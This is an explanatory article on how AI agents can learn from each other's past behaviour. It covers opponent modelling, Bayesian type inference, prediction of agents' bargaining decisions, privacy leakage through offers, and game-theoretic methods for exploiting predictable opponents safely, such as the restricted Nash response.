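# Information asymmetry when AI agents can observe each other's past behaviour

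## What an agent's record reveals, and to whom

AI agents are programs, most of which now run on a large language model, that browse websites, buy and sell, bargain and play games for a person or a company. Their actions leave traces, which another agent may be able to read before dealing with them. This is a case of information asymmetry, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines as a situation where interacting agents have different levels of information relevant to a joint action. Its example is the sale of a used car, where the seller knows more about the car's condition than the buyer does. When agents leave logs, one side can likewise know more about how the other behaves.

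Suppose two agents are bargaining over a car. The seller's agent advertises it at $15,000 and has private orders not to go below $12,000, which is the seller's reservation price, the worst price at which a side would still agree to a deal. The figures come from a test item in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a benchmark of agents' loyalty to the people they act for. A buyer's agent with no other information can only ask for the lowest price and hope the seller's agent carelessly reveals it. But if the buyer's agent has logs of the same agent's earlier sales, and in most of them the price came down by about a fifth when the buyer stayed patient, it can aim for $12,000 from the start.

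An agent's record is whatever an observer can see of its earlier actions. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) studies nearly the same situation as the car sale. Its predictor forecasts an unfamiliar agent's decisions from at most sixteen complete games that the agent played before, without access to the agent's language model, instructions or code. The study uses artificial bargaining games because real marketplace logs are rarely public, and most of the evidence on the subject has the same limitation.

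### What an observer can learn

An observer can search an agent's record for the agent's strategy, the identity of the model that runs it, and private facts about the person it serves.

An agent's strategy is the rule, possibly a random one, by which it chooses its actions. The record contains the actions but not the rule, so an observer has to estimate the rule from them. This estimate is called an opponent model, even when the other agent is a trading partner.

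Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) found in *Known By Their Actions* that a website can often tell from an agent's clicks and pauses which language model it runs on. Anyone who knows the model can then use everything already known about it, including how it behaves in situations where nobody has watched this particular agent.

An agent's offers can reveal private facts even when cryptography protects them. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of an agent negotiating a health insurance premium for a client whose secret budget is $3,000. The agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The second increase is 40% of the first, and if increases keep shrinking at that rate, the offers level off at about $3,017. The insurer can therefore estimate the budget to within 1%. Agents also reveal private facts in conversation, more often through hints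 than outright. In the simulated negotiations of *MAGPIE* (2025), GPT-4, an older model, partly revealed 48.8% of the private items and fully revealed 11.0% when its instructions only implied that they were private.

What an agent's record reveals about its strategy can quickly become outdated, because the agent may get new instructions or its owner may swap the model. Neither change affects the client's budget, so what the record reveals about the budget still holds.

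### Who has the record, who can use it, who knows about it

An agent's own encounters are the simplest source of a record. Two agents that have met only each other have seen the same events, so neither has an advantage unless one keeps a log and the other starts each session with an empty memory. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) included this imbalance in a test where a language model played 100-game matches of rock-paper-scissors against specialised programs. The programs had the full history of both players' moves, and the language model had none of it.

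Other records are open to bystanders. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, using asking prices taken from interviews with the owners. The company ran four versions of the market in parallel and showed two of them on its internal messaging system, where colleagues could read how each agent haggled. Platforms are in an even stronger position because they can log what every visiting agent does on their pages. Third parties with no stake in the deal can also watch. Rani's observer, for example, was trained on past negotiations and follows the offers and their timing without taking part.

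The first asymmetry is in who has the record. The record's value can depend on how much more its holder knows than the other side. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had a supplier and a purchaser bargain for ten rounds and varied how much the supplier knew about the purchaser's position, starting with a vague hint of urgency. When the supplier knew a great deal, it exploited the purchaser. A moderate advantage could lead to market failure, which leaves the informed side with nothing to exploit. The experimenters gave the supplier its information directly, but a record can provide similar facts.

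Observers with the same record can differ in how well they use it. Shapira and colleagues gave the same sixteen games to two kinds of predictor and tested how well each predicted whether the agent would accept an offer. A large commercial language model, given the games in its prompt, did worse than a statistical model that combined the games with notes from a much smaller language model and data on how 13 other agents had played. Using a record well therefore depends partly on having other records to compare it with. Even accurate predictions do not guarantee a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told negotiating agents what the other side wanted. The agents modelled those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but did not reliably get better terms.

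The last asymmetry is that an agent may not know its behaviour is being observed. In the study by Lugoloobi and colleagues, a website passively tracks visiting agents without notifying them. An agent that is unaware of the tracking behaves as it normally would, so its record is a fair sample of its habits. If an agent expects to be observed, it has a reason to behave differently, which makes its record harder to interpret.

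### Seeing actions and seeing code

An agent's record reveals much less than its source code would. In an open-source game, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before play begins. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, contrast this with ordinary play, where the policy is a black box and others see only the final actions. A record covers only the situations that came up, while code determines what a program would do against every possible opponent. If an agent has been polite but has met only strong opponents, its record doesn't show how it would treat a weak one.

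Agents can also have partial knowledge of each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that others can question but not inspect, and agents that know little more about each other than that they share a base model. Someone who reads an agent's record usually has partial knowledge of it too.

### What a prediction is worth

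Game theory gives a way to measure the value of knowing a strategy. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard small example. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. The best response to a strategy is the one that scores highest against it. For example, the best response to someone who always plays rock is to always play paper.

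An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move at random with probability one third. A player who does this breaks even on average whatever the opponent does, so the opponent gains nothing by reading a record of that player's past moves.

Now take a player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. This player is one of the stock characters in Wang and Liu's *Observer, Not Player* (2025), which tests whether language models can recognise strategies by watching games. An opponent who knows the strategy has these options:

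| Reply | Wins | Losses | Ties | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| Always paper | 50% | 25% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Always scissors | 25% | 50% | 25% | −0.25 |
| Uniform random | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |

Always playing paper is the best response, and it earns 0.25 a round. Random play is safe but earns 0.25 less a round.

The table assumes that the opponent knows the player's strategy, but a record shows only past moves. Suppose the log shows twenty rounds with ten rocks, five papers and five scissors. The biased player could easily produce these counts. But a uniformly random player also plays ten or more rocks in twenty rounds about 9% of the time, and playing paper gains nothing on average against that player. The same counts also fit a player who repeats the cycle rock, paper, rock, scissors. Against that player, an observer who notices the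 order can win every round and earn 1 per round, while one who only counts the moves and plays paper earns an average of 0.25.

In rock-paper-scissors, people tend to open with rock, repeat a winning move and change a losing one, according to earlier research cited by Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*. Language models cannot simply switch to random play to avoid being predictable. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that they struggle to answer with the probabilities a user asks for.

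Most dealings between agents are not zero-sum. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner use, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting is the best response to either choice (5 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), so the only equilibrium in a single round is mutual defection, although both players prefer mutual cooperation. Such games are called mixed-motive because the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. In these games an agent may want others to read its record, since a history of cooperation can persuade a partner to cooperate.

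Bargaining is mixed-motive too. Suppose the insurer in Rani's example would accept anything above $2,500. Any price between that and the client's $3,000 budget leaves both sides better off than no deal, so they are arguing over how to split $500. An insurer that has worked out the budget can hold out for $2,990, while one that doesn't know it may demand $3,200 and lose the sale. Hammond and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the reward of a more favourable demand and the risk of refusal, and it is why private information can prevent deals that would have benefited everyone. A record that reveals the budget can therefore move money from the client to the insurer, but it can also save a deal that the insurer would have lost by asking too much.

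### Why copies are not like human opponents

An AI agent's record can reveal how other agents behave, whereas a poker player's past hands reveal mainly that player's habits. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many of the agents in use, because software is easy to duplicate and few companies can afford to train a leading model. To the extent that an agent's habits come from its model, its record also shows how other agents running on that model tend to behave. Even before meeting one of these agents, an observer can rent the same model and play against it as often as it likes, which nobody can do with a human rival.

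Two studies suggest that copies of a model, and models from the same family, share habits. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models play rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, and found that styles of play were consistent within model families. In rock-paper-scissors, the next move depended measurably on the last result in 63 of 126 model runs and for 36 of 90 people. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the exact rates may not hold today. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested copies more directly in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*. They gave four separate copies of GPT-6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash the same input, including a shared identification number, and did not let them communicate. All four copies made the same choice in about 90% of groups, compared with the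 roughly 20% expected from independent choices.

Similarity also shows up outside games. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that models' leanings between pairs of opinions correlate more strongly within a model family than across providers. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites work by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' answers to creativity tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) probably overstates the best-known claim of this kind, that a model repeats itself when it answers the same open-ended question many times and that different models also give strikingly similar answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues showed that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas pass the similarity threshold used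 in *Artificial Hivemind*. The game experiments are better evidence than essays and metaphors for predicting what an agent will do in a negotiation.

Two agents on the same model can still differ a good deal because each has its own harness, the software that lets the model act, such as its prompts, tools and browser controls. The 91 agents that Shapira and colleagues tried to predict came from a student competition and all ran on two closely related Google models, but the teams had given them different instructions, control logic and fallback rules. If an agent rejects every offer below a fixed price because a student wrote that rule, an observer can't use its record to predict how another team's agent will behave.

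## Predicting an agent's next move from its past games

Two agents on the same model can behave differently, so an observer needs an agent's own record to predict what it will do. The observer usually chooses which features of the record to count, assigns a probability to each possible strategy before looking at the data (the prior), updates those probabilities using the observed actions, and forecasts the next action.

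The features an observer tracks limit the patterns it can find. Counting moves alone misses patterns in their order, such as the earlier cycle of rock, paper, rock, scissors. To catch a habit of repeating winning moves, the observer has to keep separate counts for each result of the previous round. *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2008) generalises this by assuming that an opponent reacts to the last k rounds. A round of rock-paper-scissors has nine possible pairs of moves, so the observer has 9 situations to learn about when k is 1 and 729 when k is 3.

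### Choosing among known types

The simplest prior is a short list of candidate strategies, which game theorists call types. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, treat a type as a black-box program that takes the history so far and returns a probability for each action. An expert can write the list, or software can generate it from the rules of the game or extract it from old logs. The observer then applies Bayes' rule:

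P(type | record) = P(record | type) × P(type) ÷ (the sum of P(record | type) × P(type) over all types)

P(type) is the prior. P(record | type) is the probability that an agent of this type would have produced the observed actions. The observer calculates it by multiplying the probabilities of each action under that type.

Suppose a log contains 12 rocks, 4 papers and 4 scissors, and the list has two types: the rock-heavy player from the earlier example (half rock, a quarter each of paper and scissors) and a player who chooses uniformly at random. The rock-heavy type produces this exact sequence with probability (1/2)¹² × (1/4)⁸, or about 3.7 in a billion. The random type is about 13 times less likely to produce it, with probability (1/3)²⁰, or about 0.29 in a billion. If the observer initially thought the two types equally likely, the probability that the player is rock-heavy is now 13/14,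 or 93%. If it initially expected only one player in ten to be rock-heavy, the probability is now 59%.

The forecast averages the predictions for each type, weighted by these probabilities. With equal priors, the chance that the next move is rock is 0.93 × 1/2 + 0.07 × 1/3, or about 49%.

Albrecht and colleagues show that this method's forecasts eventually become arbitrarily accurate if the opponent keeps a single type, that type is on the list, and the observer gave every type a nonzero probability at the start.

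### Counting without a list

An observer with no list of types can use a prior that covers every possible mix of rock, paper and scissors. The common choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which has a number for each action that serves as a starting count. Ganzfried and Sun (2016) describe the update in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*. After each of the opponent's actions, the observer adds 1 to that action's count. The observer then estimates the probability of each action by dividing its count by the total.

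Starting counts of 1, 1 and 1 give a uniform prior, which treats every mix of rock, paper and scissors as equally likely. After 12 rocks, 4 papers and 4 scissors, the counts are 13, 5 and 5, so the estimates are 13/23, 5/23 and 5/23, or about 57%, 22% and 22%. The starting counts matter most when the record is short. After a single rock, the estimate for rock is 2/4, or 50%, whereas the raw frequency is 100%.

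From the same log, counting therefore gives a 57% chance that the agent plays rock next, and the list of types gives 49%. No type on the list plays rock more than half the time, so the forecast from the list can never go above 50%, however many rocks the log contains.

A Dirichlet prior is a distribution over strategies. Ganzfried and Sun prove that any reply has the same expected payoff against the whole distribution as against its average strategy, so an observer needs only the three counts to choose its next move.

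The error in the observed share of each move shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. For a player who plays rock half the time, the observed share of rock after n rounds has a standard deviation of √(0.25/n). The last column of the table is for an observer who keeps separate counts of the player's moves after each of the nine possible results of the previous round, if all nine are equally common.

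| Rounds observed | Typical error, one set of counts | Typical error, nine sets of counts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 points | 33.5 points |
| 80 | 5.6 points | 16.8 points |
| 320 | 2.8 points | 8.4 points |
| 1,280 | 1.4 points | 4.2 points |

More detailed features can reveal more about an agent, but they leave fewer past examples of each situation. Texas hold'em is an extreme case, with about 10¹⁸ states. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012) point out in *Bayes' Bluff* that a player will almost certainly never see the same situation twice, so keeping separate counts for each situation is useless. *Bayes' Bluff* instead uses an expert-designed prior in which ten numbers determine a complete strategy. One of these numbers is how often a player bluffs compared with the optimal rate, so evidence of bluffing in one hand changes the forecast for all the others.

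### Forecasting unfamiliar bargaining agents

Agents that haggle in free text hardly ever repeat a situation, so Shapira and colleagues let their predictor learn from other agents' games as well. Those other agents were 13 models from six companies, all from 2024 or early 2025, which played under identical instructions and made about 197,000 accept-or-reject decisions. The targets were 91 student-built agents, all new to the predictor. They came from only 34 teams, and each team's revised versions counted as separate agents, so they are probably less varied than 91 independently built agents would be.

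The agents played two games. In bargaining, they split a sum of money that usually lost value with each round of delay. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggled over the price of one item. For each agent, the predictor received K complete earlier games (K from 0 to 16) and predicted the agent's decisions in other games. It predicted whether the agent would accept an offer and, separately, what the agent would offer next.

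The predictor treats each decision as a row in a table. The row contains the state of the game, such as the round number, the current offer and up to five earlier rounds, along with a condensed version of the dialogue. It also identifies the agent, so the predictor can separate that agent's habits from those of agents in general. TabPFN, a model built to predict from tables without retraining, then predicts the target's next decision using up to 3,000 rows from the source agents and the rows from the target's K games.

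The remaining entries come from a technique the researchers call LLM-as-Observer. A small language model, with one to three billion parameters, reads the game's public state and the dialogue, and is prompted for the target's next decision. The researchers discard its answer and keep its hidden state, the numbers inside the network as it processes the text. The small model is not given the target's earlier games, so all the learning about the individual agent comes from the table.

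They scored the accept-or-reject forecasts by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen offer that the agent accepted a higher score than a randomly chosen one that it rejected. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, so an AUC of 0.83 means the predictor ranks 83% of such pairs correctly. AUC doesn't measure whether offers with a forecast of 70% are accepted 70% of the time, which a negotiator deciding how much to risk would also want to know.

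With 16 earlier games, adding the small model's hidden state raised AUC by 0.040 in bargaining and 0.049 in negotiation. It also improved forecasts of the next offer in bargaining, reducing the typical error on a $10,000 split by 14%, from $552 to $473. It did not clearly improve offer forecasts in negotiation, because the earlier offers already predicted the next one well.

The gain in predicting accept-or-reject decisions is less certain in negotiation than in bargaining. In a separate comparison, adding the hidden state of one small model, Gemma-2-2B, to a predictor that used only the state of the game raised its score from 0.827 to only 0.838 in negotiation, compared with 0.756 to 0.793 in bargaining. Gemma's own answers were nearly useless as predictions, with an AUC of 0.548 in bargaining and 0.403 in negotiation, so any improvement came from its hidden state.

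The commercial model that did worse when prompted directly with the games was Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are the AUC scores of both methods for accept-or-reject forecasts in negotiation, with Qwen3-1.7B as the small model:

| Earlier games of the target (K) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table with hidden state | 0.808 | 0.825 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.852 |
| Direct prompting | 0.486 | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.713 | 0.785 |

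Direct prompting starts at chance and depends entirely on the target's past games. In negotiation, the tabular predictor scores 0.81 without any of those games, and sixteen of them add only about four points, so most of its accuracy comes from general patterns in how agents behave. In bargaining, its best version rose from 0.67 with no earlier games to 0.83 with sixteen. Removing the entry that identifies the agent also lowered the score by about five points in bargaining but only one in negotiation. The same predictor therefore benefits much more from an agent's own record in bargaining than in negotiation.

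Direct prompting was especially poor at forecasting amounts. In bargaining, even with sixteen earlier games, its predictions for the typical agent were further off than always guessing that agent's average offer. But the main comparison used Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off. In a pilot on five agents per game, with sixteen earlier games, turning reasoning on raised the AUC from 0.733 to 0.806 in bargaining but lowered it from 0.720 to 0.642 in negotiation. The tabular predictor scored 0.881 and 0.750 on the same agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an old model, so a current one might well close some of the gap.

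### When part of the record is hidden

Counting works only if the observer knows which situation each action came from. In poker the situation includes the opponent's cards, and these stay hidden whenever someone folds. In a small example from Ganzfried and Sun, the opponent gets a king or a jack with equal probability and then makes a big or a small bet. The observer sees the bet but not the card.

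Suppose the observer starts with counts of 10 big bets and 3 small ones when the opponent holds a king, and 4 big bets and 9 small ones when it holds a jack. It therefore estimates that the opponent bets big with a jack 4/13 of the time, or 30.8%. Now the opponent bets big. If the observer saw that the card was a jack, the estimate would rise to 5/14, or 35.7%. If the card stays hidden, the observer has to allow for both possibilities. Going by the starting counts, 4 out of 14 big bets come from a jack, so the new estimate is 4/14 × 5/14 + 10/14 × 4/13, or 32.2%. The estimate rises less than a third as much as it would if the observer saw the jack.

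A longer record doesn't necessarily help. Ganzfried and Sun ran simulations in which the observer never saw the opponent's cards, and their method roughly broke even both at the start and after 25 hands. A player who knew the opponent's strategy would have won about $0.50 a hand. Much of this shortfall arose because the method's prior treated kings and jacks alike. If half of all bets are big, the opponent may be betting big only with kings or only with jacks, and the observer can't tell which from the bets alone, however many it sees. It needs to see some of the cards, or to know beforehand how players tend to play them.

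In ordinary poker the players show their cards if nobody folds, so the observer gets some complete observations. For the folded hands, Southey and colleagues add up the probabilities over every hand the opponent could have held. They also describe how a model without a prior can keep repeating a mistake. Vexbot, an earlier poker program, could wrongly infer that its opponent always had a winning hand. It would then keep folding, which ended each hand before anyone showed their cards, so it never got the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.

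An agent's hidden budget makes its past negotiations hard to interpret, as a hidden card does in a card game. A refusal looks the same in the log whether it came from a tight budget or a stubborn negotiating style. Conversation can help a little. Cosentino and colleagues found that agents could infer a partner's preferences better than chance from conversation alone.

Sometimes the observer cannot see what the other agent does. In *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht trained a model to reconstruct other agents' observations and actions from what the learning agent could see. The model had the true data during training but not afterwards. Agents with this model generally received more reward than agents without it, and in some cases about as much as agents that still had the true data. But the other agents used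 a small set of fixed strategies, so the model had far fewer possibilities to tell apart than it would in an open market.

### Situations the record never reached

A long and complete record can still leave out the situation that matters. Chakraborty and Stone give an example from the prisoner's dilemma. One opponent always cooperates, while another plays grim trigger, cooperating until the other player defects once and then defecting forever. Against a partner who always cooperates, the two leave identical records. Both would produce that record with probability 1, so under Bayes' rule the observer's beliefs stay unchanged, however long the record is.

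Only a defection can distinguish an unconditional cooperator from grim trigger, and a single defection against grim trigger ends cooperation for good. Suppose there are 100 rounds, with the same payoffs as before (3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator). An observer that keeps cooperating earns 300 against either strategy. One that defects throughout earns 500 against the unconditional cooperator but only 104 against grim trigger. Defecting is therefore worthwhile only if the observer thinks the unconditional cooperator is at least about as likely as grim trigger.

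Chakraborty and Stone conclude that no learner can play optimally against both opponents unless it can restart the game. They point out that an observer can in effect restart when it meets many opponents from the same population, as an auctioneer does with a pool of bidders. The observer can sacrifice cooperation with one opponent to learn what to expect from the next. Agents that run on the same model are such a population, so an observer could first try the defection on a rented copy. The result would apply to the real agent only if its harness didn't change how it responds.

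Their learning algorithm assumes that in any situation it hasn't seen, the opponent will do whatever benefits the learner most. This optimism leads it to try unfamiliar situations until it finds out otherwise. One test opponent kept cooperating as long as the learner had cooperated at least once in the last three rounds. After about ten rounds, the algorithm had settled into a repeating cycle of two defections and one cooperation. A record of steady cooperation would never have revealed that the opponent tolerated two defections in a row. In another version, the algorithm spent 20 rounds building a rough model of each new opponent, then used the closest match among its stored models for the next 80 rounds.

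An observer who only reads a log of other agents' dealings can't run such tests and sees only the situations those agents happened to create. For this reason, *RevengeBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can work out another player's program from its behaviour, includes a protocol that lets the model probe the player.

Even a well-chosen test may not reveal an opponent's type. Albrecht and colleagues describe two types that cooperate as long as the observer does. After a defection, one switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. If the observer defects once and the opponent switches, the evidence favours the second type by five to one. It will never get stronger, because both types behave identically from then on. The observer can still predict every later move without knowing which type it faces.

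Planning can take the value of information into account. In the method that Albrecht and colleagues analyse, the observer works out how each possible action would change its beliefs and later earnings, so it tests the opponent when it expects to gain more from what it learns than it loses by testing. This requires the opponent's true type to be on the observer's list of possible types. Language-model agents don't reliably explore on their own. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds to choose between two peers for a task, one better than the other. They typically committed to one peer within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one.

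### Opponents who change

All these methods become unreliable if the opponent changes its strategy, because old data then mislead the observer. The opponent may be improving or adapting to the observer. Suppose a player has played 50 rocks, 25 papers and 25 scissors, then switches permanently to paper. An observer who counts every round needs to see 26 more papers before paper overtakes rock as the predicted move. One who counts only the last 20 rounds would notice after about five, but its estimates would always have the 11-point error of a 20-round record.

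A list of types can fail more abruptly. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of an opponent that switches at random between always choosing action A and always choosing action B. Once both actions have appeared, neither type could have produced the whole record, so both have a probability of zero and Bayes' rule no longer gives an answer. The standard rule multiplies the probabilities of the individual actions. Adding them instead solves this problem but can cause errors with an opponent that never changes. If the opponent always plays A and the alternative is a type that plays A half the time, adding settles at a probability of two thirds for the correct type, while multiplying would converge on certainty.

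Opponents are hardest to forecast when they are also modelling the observer. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested language models in a repeated game of hide-and-seek, where both players choose between two actions and the seeker wins if the choices match. Some opponents were programs that updated their beliefs about the language model after every round. The researchers knew these beliefs exactly, so they could measure the quality of a model's forecasts separately from how well it played.

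After training on examples of good moves, a small Qwen model earned more against the opponent it had trained on, but its probability forecasts were still worse than always answering 50%. When there are only two actions to choose from, a forecast of 51% leads to the same choice as one of 99%, so a player can win with poor forecasts.

Xie and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, on 54 decisions from six recorded matches. It chose the best action 66.7% of the time when it had to infer the opponent's belief from the history, and 96.3% of the time when the researchers supplied the true belief. The sample is small, but the large gap suggests that GPT-5.4 was much worse at inferring the opponent's belief than at acting on it.

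## Exploiting a predictable opponent, and the risk of doing so

Even a good forecast of an opponent can be wrong, and an agent that plays a best response to it has no protection against the error. If the insurer in the earlier example trusted its estimate of $3,017 and demanded $3,015, the client with the $3,000 budget would refuse. The insurer would lose a sale that could have brought it almost $500 more than its minimum.

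The other danger is that the opponent reacts. The best response to the rock-heavy player from the earlier examples (half rock, a quarter each of paper and scissors) is to play paper every time. Jeary and Turrini (2023) note in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that every strategy has at least one best response that, like this one, involves no randomness. A player who uses such a response becomes predictable and leaves a record of its own. If the opponent notices the pattern and switches to scissors, it wins every round.

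### How much a strategy can lose

Exploitability measures the most that a strategy can lose in this way. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) give the formula for two-player zero-sum games in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*:

ex(σ₁) = max over σ₂ of (v₁ − u₁(σ₁, σ₂))

Here σ₁ is the player's strategy, σ₂ is any strategy the opponent could choose, and u₁ is the player's average payoff from playing σ₁ against σ₂. The value of the game, v₁, is the player's average payoff when both sides play equilibrium strategies, which is 0 in rock-paper-scissors. Random play averages 0 against every strategy, so its exploitability is 0. Always playing paper averages −1 against scissors, so its exploitability is 1, the highest possible.

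A cautious player might play paper with probability w and choose uniformly at random the rest of the time. The random part averages 0 against any opponent, so the player's expected payoff per round is 0.25w if the estimate is right and −w if the opponent switches to scissors. With w at 0.2, those payoffs are 0.05 and −0.2.

A smaller w shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so the possible loss is always four times the possible gain. If the opponent will either keep to the estimated strategy or switch to scissors, exploiting it raises the player's expected payoff only when the player is more than 80% sure that the opponent won't switch.

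Most opponents aren't that well prepared. Davis (2015) argues in a master's thesis that exploitability is a limited measure of a strategy's strength because it ignores how likely the worst case is. Exploitability can correlate poorly with a strategy's results against a range of opponents. For example, an agent that never reads records may never punish a player who always chooses paper.

### What happened to best responses in poker

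Johanson and colleagues tested best responses in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They modelled seven poker programs by counting how often each one took each action in each situation, typically over 5 million hands. They treated similar hands as identical so that situations would repeat, which cut the game to about 6 billion states. Then they computed a best response to each model and played each response against all seven programs and CFR5, a near-equilibrium program.

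The results are in millibets (thousandths of a small bet) per hand, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. The best response to A60, a very weak program, beat it by 2,170 but lost to every other program by 305 to 701. The best responses to the other six programs all lost to A60, although CFR5, which was not designed to exploit A60, beat it by 93.

Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same algorithm and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to S1239 beat it by 106 millibets a hand, while the best response to S1399 beat S1239 by only 75. A strategy tuned to an agent's past behaviour could therefore do worse after even a minor update to that agent.

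### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues propose a remedy called the restricted Nash response, for use against an opponent whose designer has probably made some improvements since the observer built its model. The observer chooses p, the probability that the opponent still plays as the model predicts, and assumes that the rest of the time the opponent can play anything, including whatever would hurt the observer most. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as a game that starts with a coin flip only the opponent can see. The observer solves this game for its equilibrium, and its own strategy in that equilibrium is the restricted Nash response.

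With p at 0, the result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and with p at 1 it is the best response to the model. Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to work out the cases in between for the rock-heavy player:

| Probability that the opponent follows the model (p) | Restricted Nash response | Gain per round if the model is right | Largest possible loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Uniformly random | 0 | 0 |
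| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | One third rock, two thirds paper | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

If p is below 2/3, the opponent has enough freedom to balance out its extra rocks, so the observer has nothing to exploit. Between 2/3 and 8/9, the observer plays mostly paper and adds some rock, which beats the scissors that would punish paper and breaks even against the rock-heavy player. The earlier mixture of paper and random play would have to risk 0.67 a round to earn the same 0.17, because it sometimes plays scissors, which lose to rock-heavy play and don't protect paper.

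Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy earns more against the model than the restricted Nash response without also being more exploitable. Suppose another strategy earned more against the model and was no more exploitable. When the opponent is free to play anything, it inflicts the largest possible loss on the restricted Nash response, so the other strategy would do at least as well there. It would therefore earn more in the modified game overall, which is impossible because the restricted Nash response is a best response in that game.

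In the poker experiment, they chose p for each opponent so that the response's exploitability was about 100 millibets a hand. These are the results for the strategies aimed at A60, with CFR5 for comparison:

| Strategy | Against A60 | Worst result against the other programs | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | +2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | +582 | −45 | +78 |
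| CFR5 (near-equilibrium) | +93 | 0 | +56 |

The restricted Nash response gave up almost three quarters of the winnings against A60, but it still won six times as much as CFR5 did and lost very little to any other opponent. It also did better against opponents that closely resembled the one it was designed for. For example, the restricted Nash response to S1399 beat S1239 by 105, only 6 less than the response designed for S1239.

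An observer may not know in advance which of its models fits its opponent. Johanson and colleagues therefore gave an adaptive player four counter-strategies and let it shift towards whichever was winning. They tested it in 1,000-hand matches against two programs that others had entered in a 2006 poker competition. The player won more than CFR5 did when its counter-strategies were restricted Nash responses, but did poorly when they were best responses. The best-response version had a good average against the four familiar programs, but this came entirely from one very weak opponent.

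The method must solve the whole game again for each new opponent model, which is too slow in very large games. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) avoids this by training one evaluation function per game, which can guide responses to any opponent model during play.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted Nash response can still lose more than equilibrium play would. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that a player can sometimes exploit an opponent and still guarantee the value of the game. The player starts with an equilibrium strategy and risks only what the opponent has already given away through mistakes. According to Jeary and Turrini, Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that safe exploitation was impossible.

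A player can safely exploit only the mistakes that Ganzfried and Sandholm call gifts. A gift is a strategy that loses something even against an equilibrium strategy. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because random play, its equilibrium strategy, averages 0 against everything. A player who insists on complete safety therefore can't exploit the rock-heavy player's bias, because doing so requires taking a risk.

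Suppose, though, that the opponent can also forfeit a round, which loses 1 whatever the other player does. The player keeps a running budget, k, which starts at 0. In each round it:

1. picks a strategy whose exploitability is no greater than k;
2. sees what the opponent does;
3. adds to k the average payoff of its chosen strategy against that action, minus the value of the game.

When k is 0, the player has to choose at random. If the opponent plays rock, paper or scissors, k stays at 0, but if it forfeits, k rises to 1. The player can now safely play paper instead of choosing at random. If the opponent answers with scissors, k falls back to 0 and the player goes back to choosing at random. If the opponent plays rock, k rises to 2.

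The budget, k, is based on average payoffs, so winning a round by chance doesn't allow the player to take more risk. Since k never falls below 0, the player's expected total never falls below what equilibrium play guarantees. An opponent who makes deliberate mistakes to set a trap first loses at least as much, on average, as the trap can win back.

Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms differ in how they use the budget. One uses it in every round, choosing the strategy that does best against the opponent model among those whose possible loss is within the budget. Another waits until the budget covers the possible loss from the full best response. A third saves its budget for the end of the match and exploits fully once it can cover the possible loss in all the remaining rounds.

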